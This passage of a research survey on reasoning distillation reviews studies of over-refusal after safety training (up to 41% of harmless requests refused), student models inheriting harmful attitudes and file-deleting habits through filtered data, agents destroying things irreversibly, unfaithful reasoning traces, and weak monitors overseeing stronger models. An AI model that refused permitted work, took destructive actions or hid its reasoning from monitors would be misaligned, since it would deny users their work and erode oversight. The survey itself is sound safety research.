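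Toxicity hardly differed, but the students stereotyped at least twice as often. They leaked less private data, partly because they refused more often. They refused to answer almost a third of harmless moral questions, yet scored 20% for safety on a set of harmful requests, compared with 80% for the instruction-tuned models.

This comparison can't show what distillation removed, because DeepSeek made these four students from base and mathematics models that had not had the instruction-tuned models' safety training. The study's three s1.1 models are a better test of what distillation removes, because they began as instruction-tuned Qwen models and were then trained on a stronger model's traces. Their toxicity was 41.93% on benign prompts, and they refused 82.73% of the moral questions. They also refused about three-quarters of ordinary news questions, so the training may have damaged them more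 generally.

Kini and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour gets worse as it drifts from its instruction-tuned counterpart, measured by KL divergence. But drift predicts behaviour only imperfectly. On benign toxicity prompts, the smallest distilled student had drifted about as far as a model trained with RL (357 compared with 346), but distilled students as a group were much less toxic than the RL group (20% compared with 31%).

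### Adding reasoning about safety

A distilled student may imitate the style of careful deliberation without actually deliberating. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests this as one reason refusals by DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning trace. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision whether to refuse developed more gradually. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

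One remedy is to add traces in which a model considers whether a request is safe, but this reasoning can be flawed even when the final response is safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students could still produce harmful responses after training on safe responses from reasoning models. In some of the traces, the model never recognised the danger, wavered over whether to help, or supplied harmful details. A filter that checks only the final response would miss these problems.

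Safety training can restore a student's refusals, but it can also make the student refuse many harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. With either method, the student got a perfect safety score when the harmful aim was stated outright, but a lower one when it had to infer the aim from scattered fragments. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

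In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety traces from Qwen3-8B improved the safety of a DeepSeek student by 25.3%, but training on another model family's safety traces consistently reduced reasoning performance. The paper's method instead trains the student on its own responses, which it writes after being told that the prompt is harmful.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training students on a teacher's refusals lowered every student's GSM8K score and could make students easier to jailbreak. Using only simple refusals reduced successful jailbreaks by 1.71 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.67 for Llama-3-8B but still increased them by 6.98 for Gemma-2-2B, and the loss of reasoning remained.

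### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest without the instruction about cats, then ask it for its favourite animal.

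In Nief and colleagues' version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its standard opening instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers told it in both training and testing that it was ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues also found that students could inherit harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning traces.

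The effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo later observed transfer in a small model while updating all its weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

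### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher on average, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. Chauhan and Shah (2026) restate this theorem in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*.

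Squared error gives a simple version of the argument. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to changes in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

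The student's change in weights can't point away from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher and student both start with two weights of zero, and training changes the teacher's to 1 and 0.5. On an input of $(1, -1)$, the teacher outputs 0.5 and the student outputs 0. A training step of size 0.1 toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights to 0.05 and −0.05. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the student's weights are closer to the teacher's overall.

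If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs reflects everything that separates them, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be over a full training run.

Chauhan and Shah tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. They gave the teacher and student the same starting weights, trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student recognised 54.3% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When they trained the teacher with much larger steps, its weights moved too far from the shared starting point for this to work. The teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but the student fell to 10.4%.

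In language models, a shared starting point helps traits transfer from teacher to student but isn't essential. Tang and colleagues trained small models on numbers generated by teachers that preferred particular animals. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median rise in the runs where it did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median rise (points) |
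|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so typical transfer between unrelated models was weaker still. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. An unrelated model represents concepts differently, so it can't easily recover the preference from the same numbers.

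### Traits carried by correct reasoning

Reasoning traces contain far more than numbers, but the first results with them were modest. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teachers that favoured a particular animal solve GSM8K problems, then removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Training on the remaining traces raised the probability that a student named the animal by an average of 3.3 points across five students, while training on neutral traces lowered it slightly. Most of the average rise came from Gemma-3-4B, which gained 13.3 points, while the others gained about a point or less.

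A teacher's attitude to harm can transfer much more strongly. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and technology questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct responses. They then tested the students on workplace scenarios in which meeting a target could injure someone.

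Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the reckless one. For Granite-4.1-8B, from a different developer, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. These gaps of 28 and 23 points are close to the 31-point gap between the teachers. Natural-language reasoning can evidently transfer a trait between model families, even if lists of numbers rarely do.

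Teachers made from a Mistral model had weaker effects on students, and almost none on Granite. Students showed no consistent change in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. A tendency to take risks for a goal may transfer without any change in refusals, so a refusal test could miss it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied teachers that gave harmful advice. The teachers and students started from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, which gave harmful but coherent responses 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems raised the student's rate to 25.6%, while fine-tuning on harmless responses to more varied prompts raised it to 57.6%. Mathematics solutions therefore seem to transfer less of the harmful behaviour, though part of the rise to 25.6%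 could come from training on mathematics itself, since the 6.7% was measured before fine-tuning.

A teacher's traits can still transfer through its scores in on-policy distillation, even though the student writes all the text. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, the student gave harmful responses 24.5% of the time after mathematics training and 67.2% after training on the varied prompts. Student models in Tang and Yen's experiment also took on their teachers' attitudes this way, with smaller gaps of 7 and 9 points.

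A transferred trait can also affect a student's actions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then used it to generate plans for safe tasks. They discarded every plan that contained a word or tool related to deletion. In a simulated environment, students trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes. The rate was 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a control trained on similarly worded plans from a harmless teacher.

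That experiment used a Llama teacher and student. In a simpler test with a Qwen student, destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but they fell to 3.6% in one of the three runs. This is weak evidence that the tendency to delete transfers between model families.

### What filtering can remove

A filter can remove wrong answers, harmful instructions and open statements of a preference, but it can't remove a signal that no single example reveals. Tang and colleagues found one such signal in how often the teacher chose each number. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the original transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

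Reading each example more closely may therefore not help. Dang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model inspect 1,200 plans that had passed their keyword filter. It removed one, and transfer did not fall. They also note that filtering can create its own signal, because the tasks that survive depend on what the teacher tended to write. Askin and colleagues found that transfer persisted even when they trained the student on the mathematics dataset's own solutions and took only the token probabilities from the harmful teacher. That student gave harmful responses 21.8% of the time.

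Rewriting the data is also an unreliable way to keep a teacher's traits from transferring. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can pass to a student through faithful paraphrases. When Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the responses, the difference between the two teachers' students remained, and the rewriting models sometimes introduced their own tendencies.

It works better to remove the tokens where the reckless and cautious teachers would have chosen different words. These made up about 2% of the tokens in Tang and Yen's data and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, without significantly lowering accuracy. But finding them requires a second version of the teacher with a different attitude, so a developer would have to know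 what trait to look for.

Yanagisawa and colleagues instead changed the training, penalising the student for moving away from its original predictions, most heavily at the start. This cut the average rise in animal preference from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain on GSM8K fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. It is too early to rely on such penalties, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that regularisation, the general term for such constraints, can make the problem worse.

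Some of the teacher's influence may also remain after the student is corrected. Tang and Yen made their students more cautious with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones. Even so, students of the reckless teacher avoided harm less often than similarly trained students of the original model. Developers therefore need to test the teacher's behaviour as well as inspect its output.

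### Does the trace show how the student reached its answer?

A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasons that led the model to its answer. Distillation doesn't directly encourage faithfulness, because it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's words, whatever computation the student uses to do so. A student could also learn to omit the same reasons the teacher omits.

One test adds a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention this. The score defined in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses only the questions where the model switches:

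$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches where the trace admits using the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a hint changes 40 answers and the trace admits using it in 10 of those cases, faithfulness is 25%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% for faithfulness in a 2025 Anthropic study, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). There is no reason to expect a student that copied R1's traces perfectly to score higher. *Lie to Me* reports higher scores for a group of open-weight reasoning models, but they varied with the grading method. One AI judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword matching and another model put it at 82.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that reasoning traces often mention a hint that the final answer leaves out, so a user who sees only the answer may miss it.

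*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine an option that it then accepts for the reasons it gives. The trace would omit the hint's role, but the reasons it gives could still be why the model accepted the option.

The traces of DeepSeek's distilled students appear to influence whether they refuse a request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested these and other models and found that a model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less when its trace was held fixed. In other tasks, the trace can have little influence on the answer. The small students that Bhambri and colleagues trained on incorrect traces could still answer correctly, which suggests that they didn't depend on the reasoning they wrote.

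## Can a weaker model teach a stronger one to reason?

Distillation normally runs from a stronger model to a weaker one. Researchers also study the reverse, because people may have to train AI systems whose work they can't fully check. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) calls supervising systems much smarter than humans a core challenge for the field. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors might not be able to tell whether the code was safe to run or did what they asked. Their feedback would contain mistakes, and training could teach the system to repeat them.

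In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem in which a weak model replaced the human supervisor. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when a student outperforms the weaker teacher that supplied its training data.

### Learning from a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ended up between the two:

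$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the teacher's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of zero. But PGR doesn't account for what the student could do beforehand. A student that already scored 70% would have a PGR of 33% without any training.

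The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher they recovered only about 25%, but adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost none of it with the weakest teachers. The results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

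Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging for cases where the student is much stronger than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setting may be easier than the real one. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models. The tasks also resembled material that people had written online, so the large model's pretraining data probably included good examples of them. Pretraining data can't include human examples of abilities that no person has, so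 those abilities may be harder to draw out.

### Selecting a weak model's reasoning

A reasoning trace gives the student many more mistakes to copy than a single label does. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's traces without access to correct answers. They trained small models on half of the GSM8K training problems, with solutions, and had them write traces for the other half. They then gave the student, Llama2-70B, only the questions from that other half and a weak model's traces.

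To decide which traces to keep, they put four of the weak model's solutions in Llama2-70B's prompt as examples and had it solve the same questions. They kept the questions on which both models reached the same answer. The table shows the results with Gemma-2B, the weakest of the three teachers.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, the teacher | 25.2 |
| Llama2-70B, trained on all the weak traces | 29.0 |
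| Llama2-70B, four weak solutions in its prompt, no training | 56.5 |
| Llama2-70B, best result from training on selected traces | 60.1 |
| Llama2-70B, after further training on preferred and rejected solutions | 64.5 |

Agreement is a useful filter because two models that make different mistakes seldom give the same wrong answer. Suppose the weak model is right 25% of the time and the strong one 55%, independently, and that two wrong answers match 5% of the time. Both models are right on 13.8% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.7%, so 89% of the answers they agree on are correct. The filter is less reliable if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

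The student far outscored its teacher, even though Yang and colleagues didn't use correct answers to filter the traces. But four weak examples in the prompt alone raised the student to 56.5%, so it already had most of this ability. Training on the strong model's own solutions also generally worked better than training on the weak model's solutions to the same questions. The weak model may therefore have been more useful for checking answers than for teaching reasoning.

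The method helped much less on harder problems. On MATH, where Gemma-2B scored 11.6%, the student scored 10.0% after training on all the weak traces and 16.0% after the best version of the full method. The models agreed on so few answers that the researchers had to add unselected examples to get enough training data. They also tested the method on OlympicArena, a set of very hard competition questions, with Llama3-8B-Instruct teaching Llama3-70B. The teacher scored 11.8% and the student 15.7%, a difference of 12 questions out of 313.

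### Filtering with correct answers

Other experiments do use correct answers to select traces. This is strong supervision, since the weak model only has to produce some good solutions and doesn't have to identify them.

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which model should write the training solutions when the compute budget is fixed. Gemma2-9B has a third as many parameters as Gemma2-27B, so it can write about three solutions with the compute the larger model uses for one. If the small model solves a problem 40% of the time and the large one 50%, at least one of the small model's three attempts will succeed 78% of the time. On MATH, the smaller model produced correct solutions to 11% more problems at a low compute budget and 6% more at a high one.

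Bansal and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. In a hand check of 50 of the remaining MATH solutions from each model, faulty reasoning was still 7% more common in the smaller model's. Gemma2-27B nevertheless learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The experiment compared two sources of training data for Gemma2-27B, which was already the stronger model, and did not compare student with teacher. This is good evidence that a weaker model can be the cheaper source of training data when someone can check the answers. It doesn't show that a single solution from a weak model is better than one from a strong model, because the student received more of the weaker model's solutions.

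In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered traces. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models trained to reason with RL, and the students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | All traces | Correct traces only | Wrong traces only |
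|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

When trained only on traces with correct answers, all three students scored higher than their teachers. When trained on unfiltered traces, the 14-billion-parameter student scored slightly below its teacher, while the other two still scored above theirs. Traces with wrong answers were almost as useful as correct ones, which other researchers have also found with teachers about as strong as their students or stronger.

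But these teachers were weak only in size. Two of them scored about 15 points higher than their students did before training, so those students were learning from a stronger model, as in ordinary distillation. Every teacher had also been trained with RL to produce correct answers. This training made a difference on MATH, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 71.2% with the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not had RL.

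The 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which scored only 32.2% on MATH, is a better test of weak supervision. Training on all its traces lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. The student scored higher than its teacher in both cases. Yuan and colleagues' headline result, that weak supervision recovered 94% of the gains from RL, also comes from filtered traces. Without filtering, the figure was 58% for the same teacher and benchmark.

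### Predicting which answers to trust

If no one can check the teacher's answers, a developer could try to predict which ones are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to do this from the teacher's internal activations at the last token it wrote. The network learns from problems with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new problems between 0 and 1. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

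For mathematics, the researchers trained the trust function on MATH and applied it to a harder set of problems. They then trained the students on those problems with RL, using the teacher's trusted answers in place of correct ones. The table compares this with training on randomly chosen teacher answers and on correct answers. The teacher was Qwen3-1.7B for AIME and Qwen3-0.6B for the other tests.

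| Test and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak answers | Trusted weak answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on trusted answers worked nearly as well on AIME as training on correct ones, although only 69% of the trusted answers were right. But random weak answers produced most of the gain, and the trust function added only 2.4 points for one student and 0.6 for the other. Both students outscored the teacher before training, so by Burns and colleagues' measure, Qwen3-4B would have had a PGR of 36% with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery from the student's own starting score, which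 gives 92.5% for trusted answers and 72.5% for random ones.

On chess, students trained on trusted moves did better than those trained on the official solutions. The choice of puzzles seems to explain most of this, because the student still scored 43.6% when the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, and some of the moves it accepted were stronger than the official solution. Using each student as the teacher of a larger one raised the final score to 48.2%. The method did less well with OLMo2 models, where the 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% with trusted moves and 54.5% with correct ones.

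A trust function still requires correct answers, but for a different set of problems. After training on easier mathematics, it worked on harder mathematics, which is the kind of transfer oversight would require. However, it became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies a related form of data selection to models that judge individual steps of biological reasoning, where the available labels are imperfect.

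### Transferring a change in behaviour

A stronger model that learns to match a weaker one can get worse. Zhang, Chai and colleagues saw this when they swapped student and teacher in on-policy distillation. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid it by transferring only what the weak model learned in training. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, describe one called Direct-OPD, which compares the weak model before and after RL. Each token $y_t$ that the strong student writes gets the score

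$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t)$$

Suppose RL raised the weak model's probability for a token from 0.1 to 0.3, while the strong model gives it 0.5. Training the strong model to match the weak one would lower its probability towards 0.3. Direct-OPD gives the token a score of ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, and raises the strong model's probability because the weak model became more likely to use the token. W2S-OPD adds the weak model's change to the strong model's own predictions, then trains the strong model to match the result. OPRD uses the change to adjust ordinary RL on the strong model, so it still needs a program that can check the strong model's answers.

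Using a weaker model to teach a stronger one could help with oversight, because people could train a small model whose work they understand and pass the improvement on to a larger one. This works only if the same change helps both models. A habit that prevents arithmetic mistakes in a small model may do nothing for a larger one that doesn't make them.

### Leaving the strong model unchanged

In Liang and colleagues' own method, Allspark, two copies of a small model take turns extending one reasoning trace, and the second copy writes the final answer. RL rewards the first copy, the teacher, when that answer is correct, while the second copy stays fixed. The teacher therefore learns to write passages that help another model reach an answer the teacher may be unable to reach alone. The researchers then replace the second copy with a stronger model, which they don't train.

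The experiments used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, taught the lab's 975-billion-parameter Inkling. Inkling's best score rose from 78.1% alone to 81.6% with the teacher. The same teacher raised Kimi K2.6's score by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra's by 5.2 or 17.7 points, depending on how long Nemotron could reason. Because the models exchange only text, differences in their tokenizers don't matter.

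Some of these gains may come from the procedure itself. When a pair of models reached the reasoning limit, the software ended the trace and asked for an answer, whereas a model working alone had to finish unprompted. Liang and colleagues also didn't test the large students with an untrained teacher, so we can't tell how much the teacher's training contributed. The 3.5-point gain for Inkling is 10 more correct attempts out of 288.

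They did include an untrained teacher in a smaller experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B steering Qwen3-4B on 128 questions in each subject.

| Teacher for Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained with ordinary RL | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained with Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Allspark's training removed the harm caused by a weak partner. But with the trained teacher, the student answered one fewer mathematics question correctly than it did alone and two more logical reasoning questions, so there is no clear benefit at this scale. Training the teacher also required correct answers. A weak teacher must be able to follow the strong model's reasoning well enough to continue it, an ability that *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to measure.

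### How a student can exceed a teacher it imitates

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, a student trained only to reproduce its teacher's answers can do better than the teacher. The models learn from images that can contain two kinds of clue, one easy to learn and one harder. For example, a dog's face may be easy to learn and its tail harder. The weak teacher can learn only the easy clues, so it guesses when an image has none. The strong student can learn both.

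Suppose that of 100 images, 40 have only the easy clue, 40 have both and 20 have only the hard clue. The teacher labels the first 80 correctly and half of the last 20, so it is right 90% of the time. Of the 60 images with the hard clue, 50 have correct labels. The student can therefore learn what the hard clue means from the teacher's labels, then classify even the images on which the teacher guessed.

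The explanation depends on images with both clues, because without them the labels on images with the hard clue would be guesses and the student could learn nothing from them. Training for too long can also undo the benefit. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the student first learned the general pattern, but its accuracy fell back close to the teacher's when training continued until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. With too little data, the student can memorise irrelevant details instead of learning the hard clue.

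Teacher mistakes that follow a pattern are a more serious problem. Suppose 15 images have both clues, 45 have only the hard one, and the teacher gets all 45 wrong in the same way. The hard clue then appears with the wrong label in three out of four images, so the student learns to associate it with that label. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the teacher guesses at random. Human supervisors often share misconceptions, so their errors may be closer to systematic than random.

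Other theoretical work also shows that a student can learn too much from a weak teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher even when both have the same capacity and train to completion. With limited examples, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it leaves out may be mostly error. The student lacks information if it gets too few examples, but it can pick up the teacher's mistakes if it gets too many. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also derives limits that depend on the teacher's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy.

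These proofs concern simple predictors, not models that write long traces, but the risk of overtraining they identify is consistent with what Burns and colleagues saw in language models. That risk also makes it hard for the developer to decide how many examples to use and when to stop training.

### Tasks that no one can check

All of these language-model experiments used correct answers, whether to train the teacher, filter its traces or fit the trust function. Researchers also used them to determine which method had worked. On a task that no one can check, a developer who trained a student on a weaker model's traces could not tell whether it had improved. The student could get worse, as it did when unfiltered traces from Yuan and colleagues' weakest teacher lowered its score by 8 points.

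Yang and colleagues' OlympicArena experiment comes closest to training on reasoning without answers, and its gain was small. In Burns and colleagues' test on human preferences, the closest to judging open-ended work, students recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Preferences are a noisy target, and the researchers improved the result with extra training on the conversations themselves. Still, the method did worst on the task that most resembles how people supervise AI systems. High recovery on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work for judging whether a long piece of research is sound or whether a model has followed its instructions honestly.

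The prospects are better where people can check some of the work. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small checked sample to decide how high a trust score should be. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked answers above a given score is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that score is no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If experts check 500 such answers and find 20 wrong, the error rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence. If they check 100 and find 4 wrong, the upper limit is 16.2%. Checking a few hundred answers could reasonably justify training on many thousands. But these limits apply only if the checked answers are a random sample of those the student will train on. If experts can check only the easier ones, the error rate on the rest could be much higher.

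## Can a weaker overseer follow a stronger model's reasoning?

When people can't check a model's answer directly, they can try to check the reasoning behind it. A monitor is a person or model that reads a model's output to catch mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning trace can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

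Like a distilled student, a monitor that is weaker than the model it watches has to use a stronger model's trace. Both therefore depend on the trace's legibility, which is how easily a weaker model or a person can follow and use it. If the trace skips steps that only a strong model can fill in, the student may not learn from it and the monitor may not be able to check it.

A student model benefits from any trace that leads it to the right answer, and can even learn from traces with mistakes in them. A monitor, however, has to notice when a trace leads to a wrong answer, so it must be able to follow an argument without accepting it.

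### Transfer utility

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how much weak models gain, without any training, from reading strong models' traces. Twelve open-weight reasoning models each attempted 7,033 problems, producing 84,396 traces. The problems were 5,000 from MATH, 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school admissions test) and 448 science questions from GPQA.

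The researchers showed two weak models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, growing portions of each trace, adding three sentences at a time. At each point, the weak model could continue the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Only traces that had reached the right answer counted. Transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy over the whole length of the trace:

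$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Here $x$ is the percentage of the trace that the weak model has read, $X$ is the set of percentages tested (2, 4, and so on up to 100), and $\mu(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy at that point. The table gives an invented example with five points instead of fifty.

| Percentage of trace shown | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Transfer utility |
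|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with model A's traces | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 58 |
| Accuracy with model B's traces | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 90 | 30 |

The complete traces from A and B are equally useful, but A's help the reader from early on, while B's help little until the end, perhaps because the answer appears there.

A model could get a high score by giving the answer in its first sentence. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues also recorded where in each trace the weak model first answered correctly. They measured how evenly those points were spread, using entropy divided by its maximum. With five possible points, this measure is 100% if the first correct answers are split equally among all five, 43% if they are split equally between two, and zero if they all fall on one.

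The table ranks the twelve models on these measures and on length, where 1 means the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length rank | Transfer utility rank | Evenness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student | 68 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
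| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked second to last on transfer utility. Across models and tasks, Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.39) between accuracy and transfer utility, though Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 scored high on both.

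The evidence that better models are less legible is thin. The reported confidence interval is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36), probably because there were so many traces, but the traces came from just twelve models. The correlation based on the table's overall rankings is about −0.17. The researchers also limited each response to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off the models that write most. This might explain why QwQ-32B scored only 51%, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), so a limit that lowered the scores of models that write more could create a negative correlation by itself. However, adjusting for length barely changed the result.

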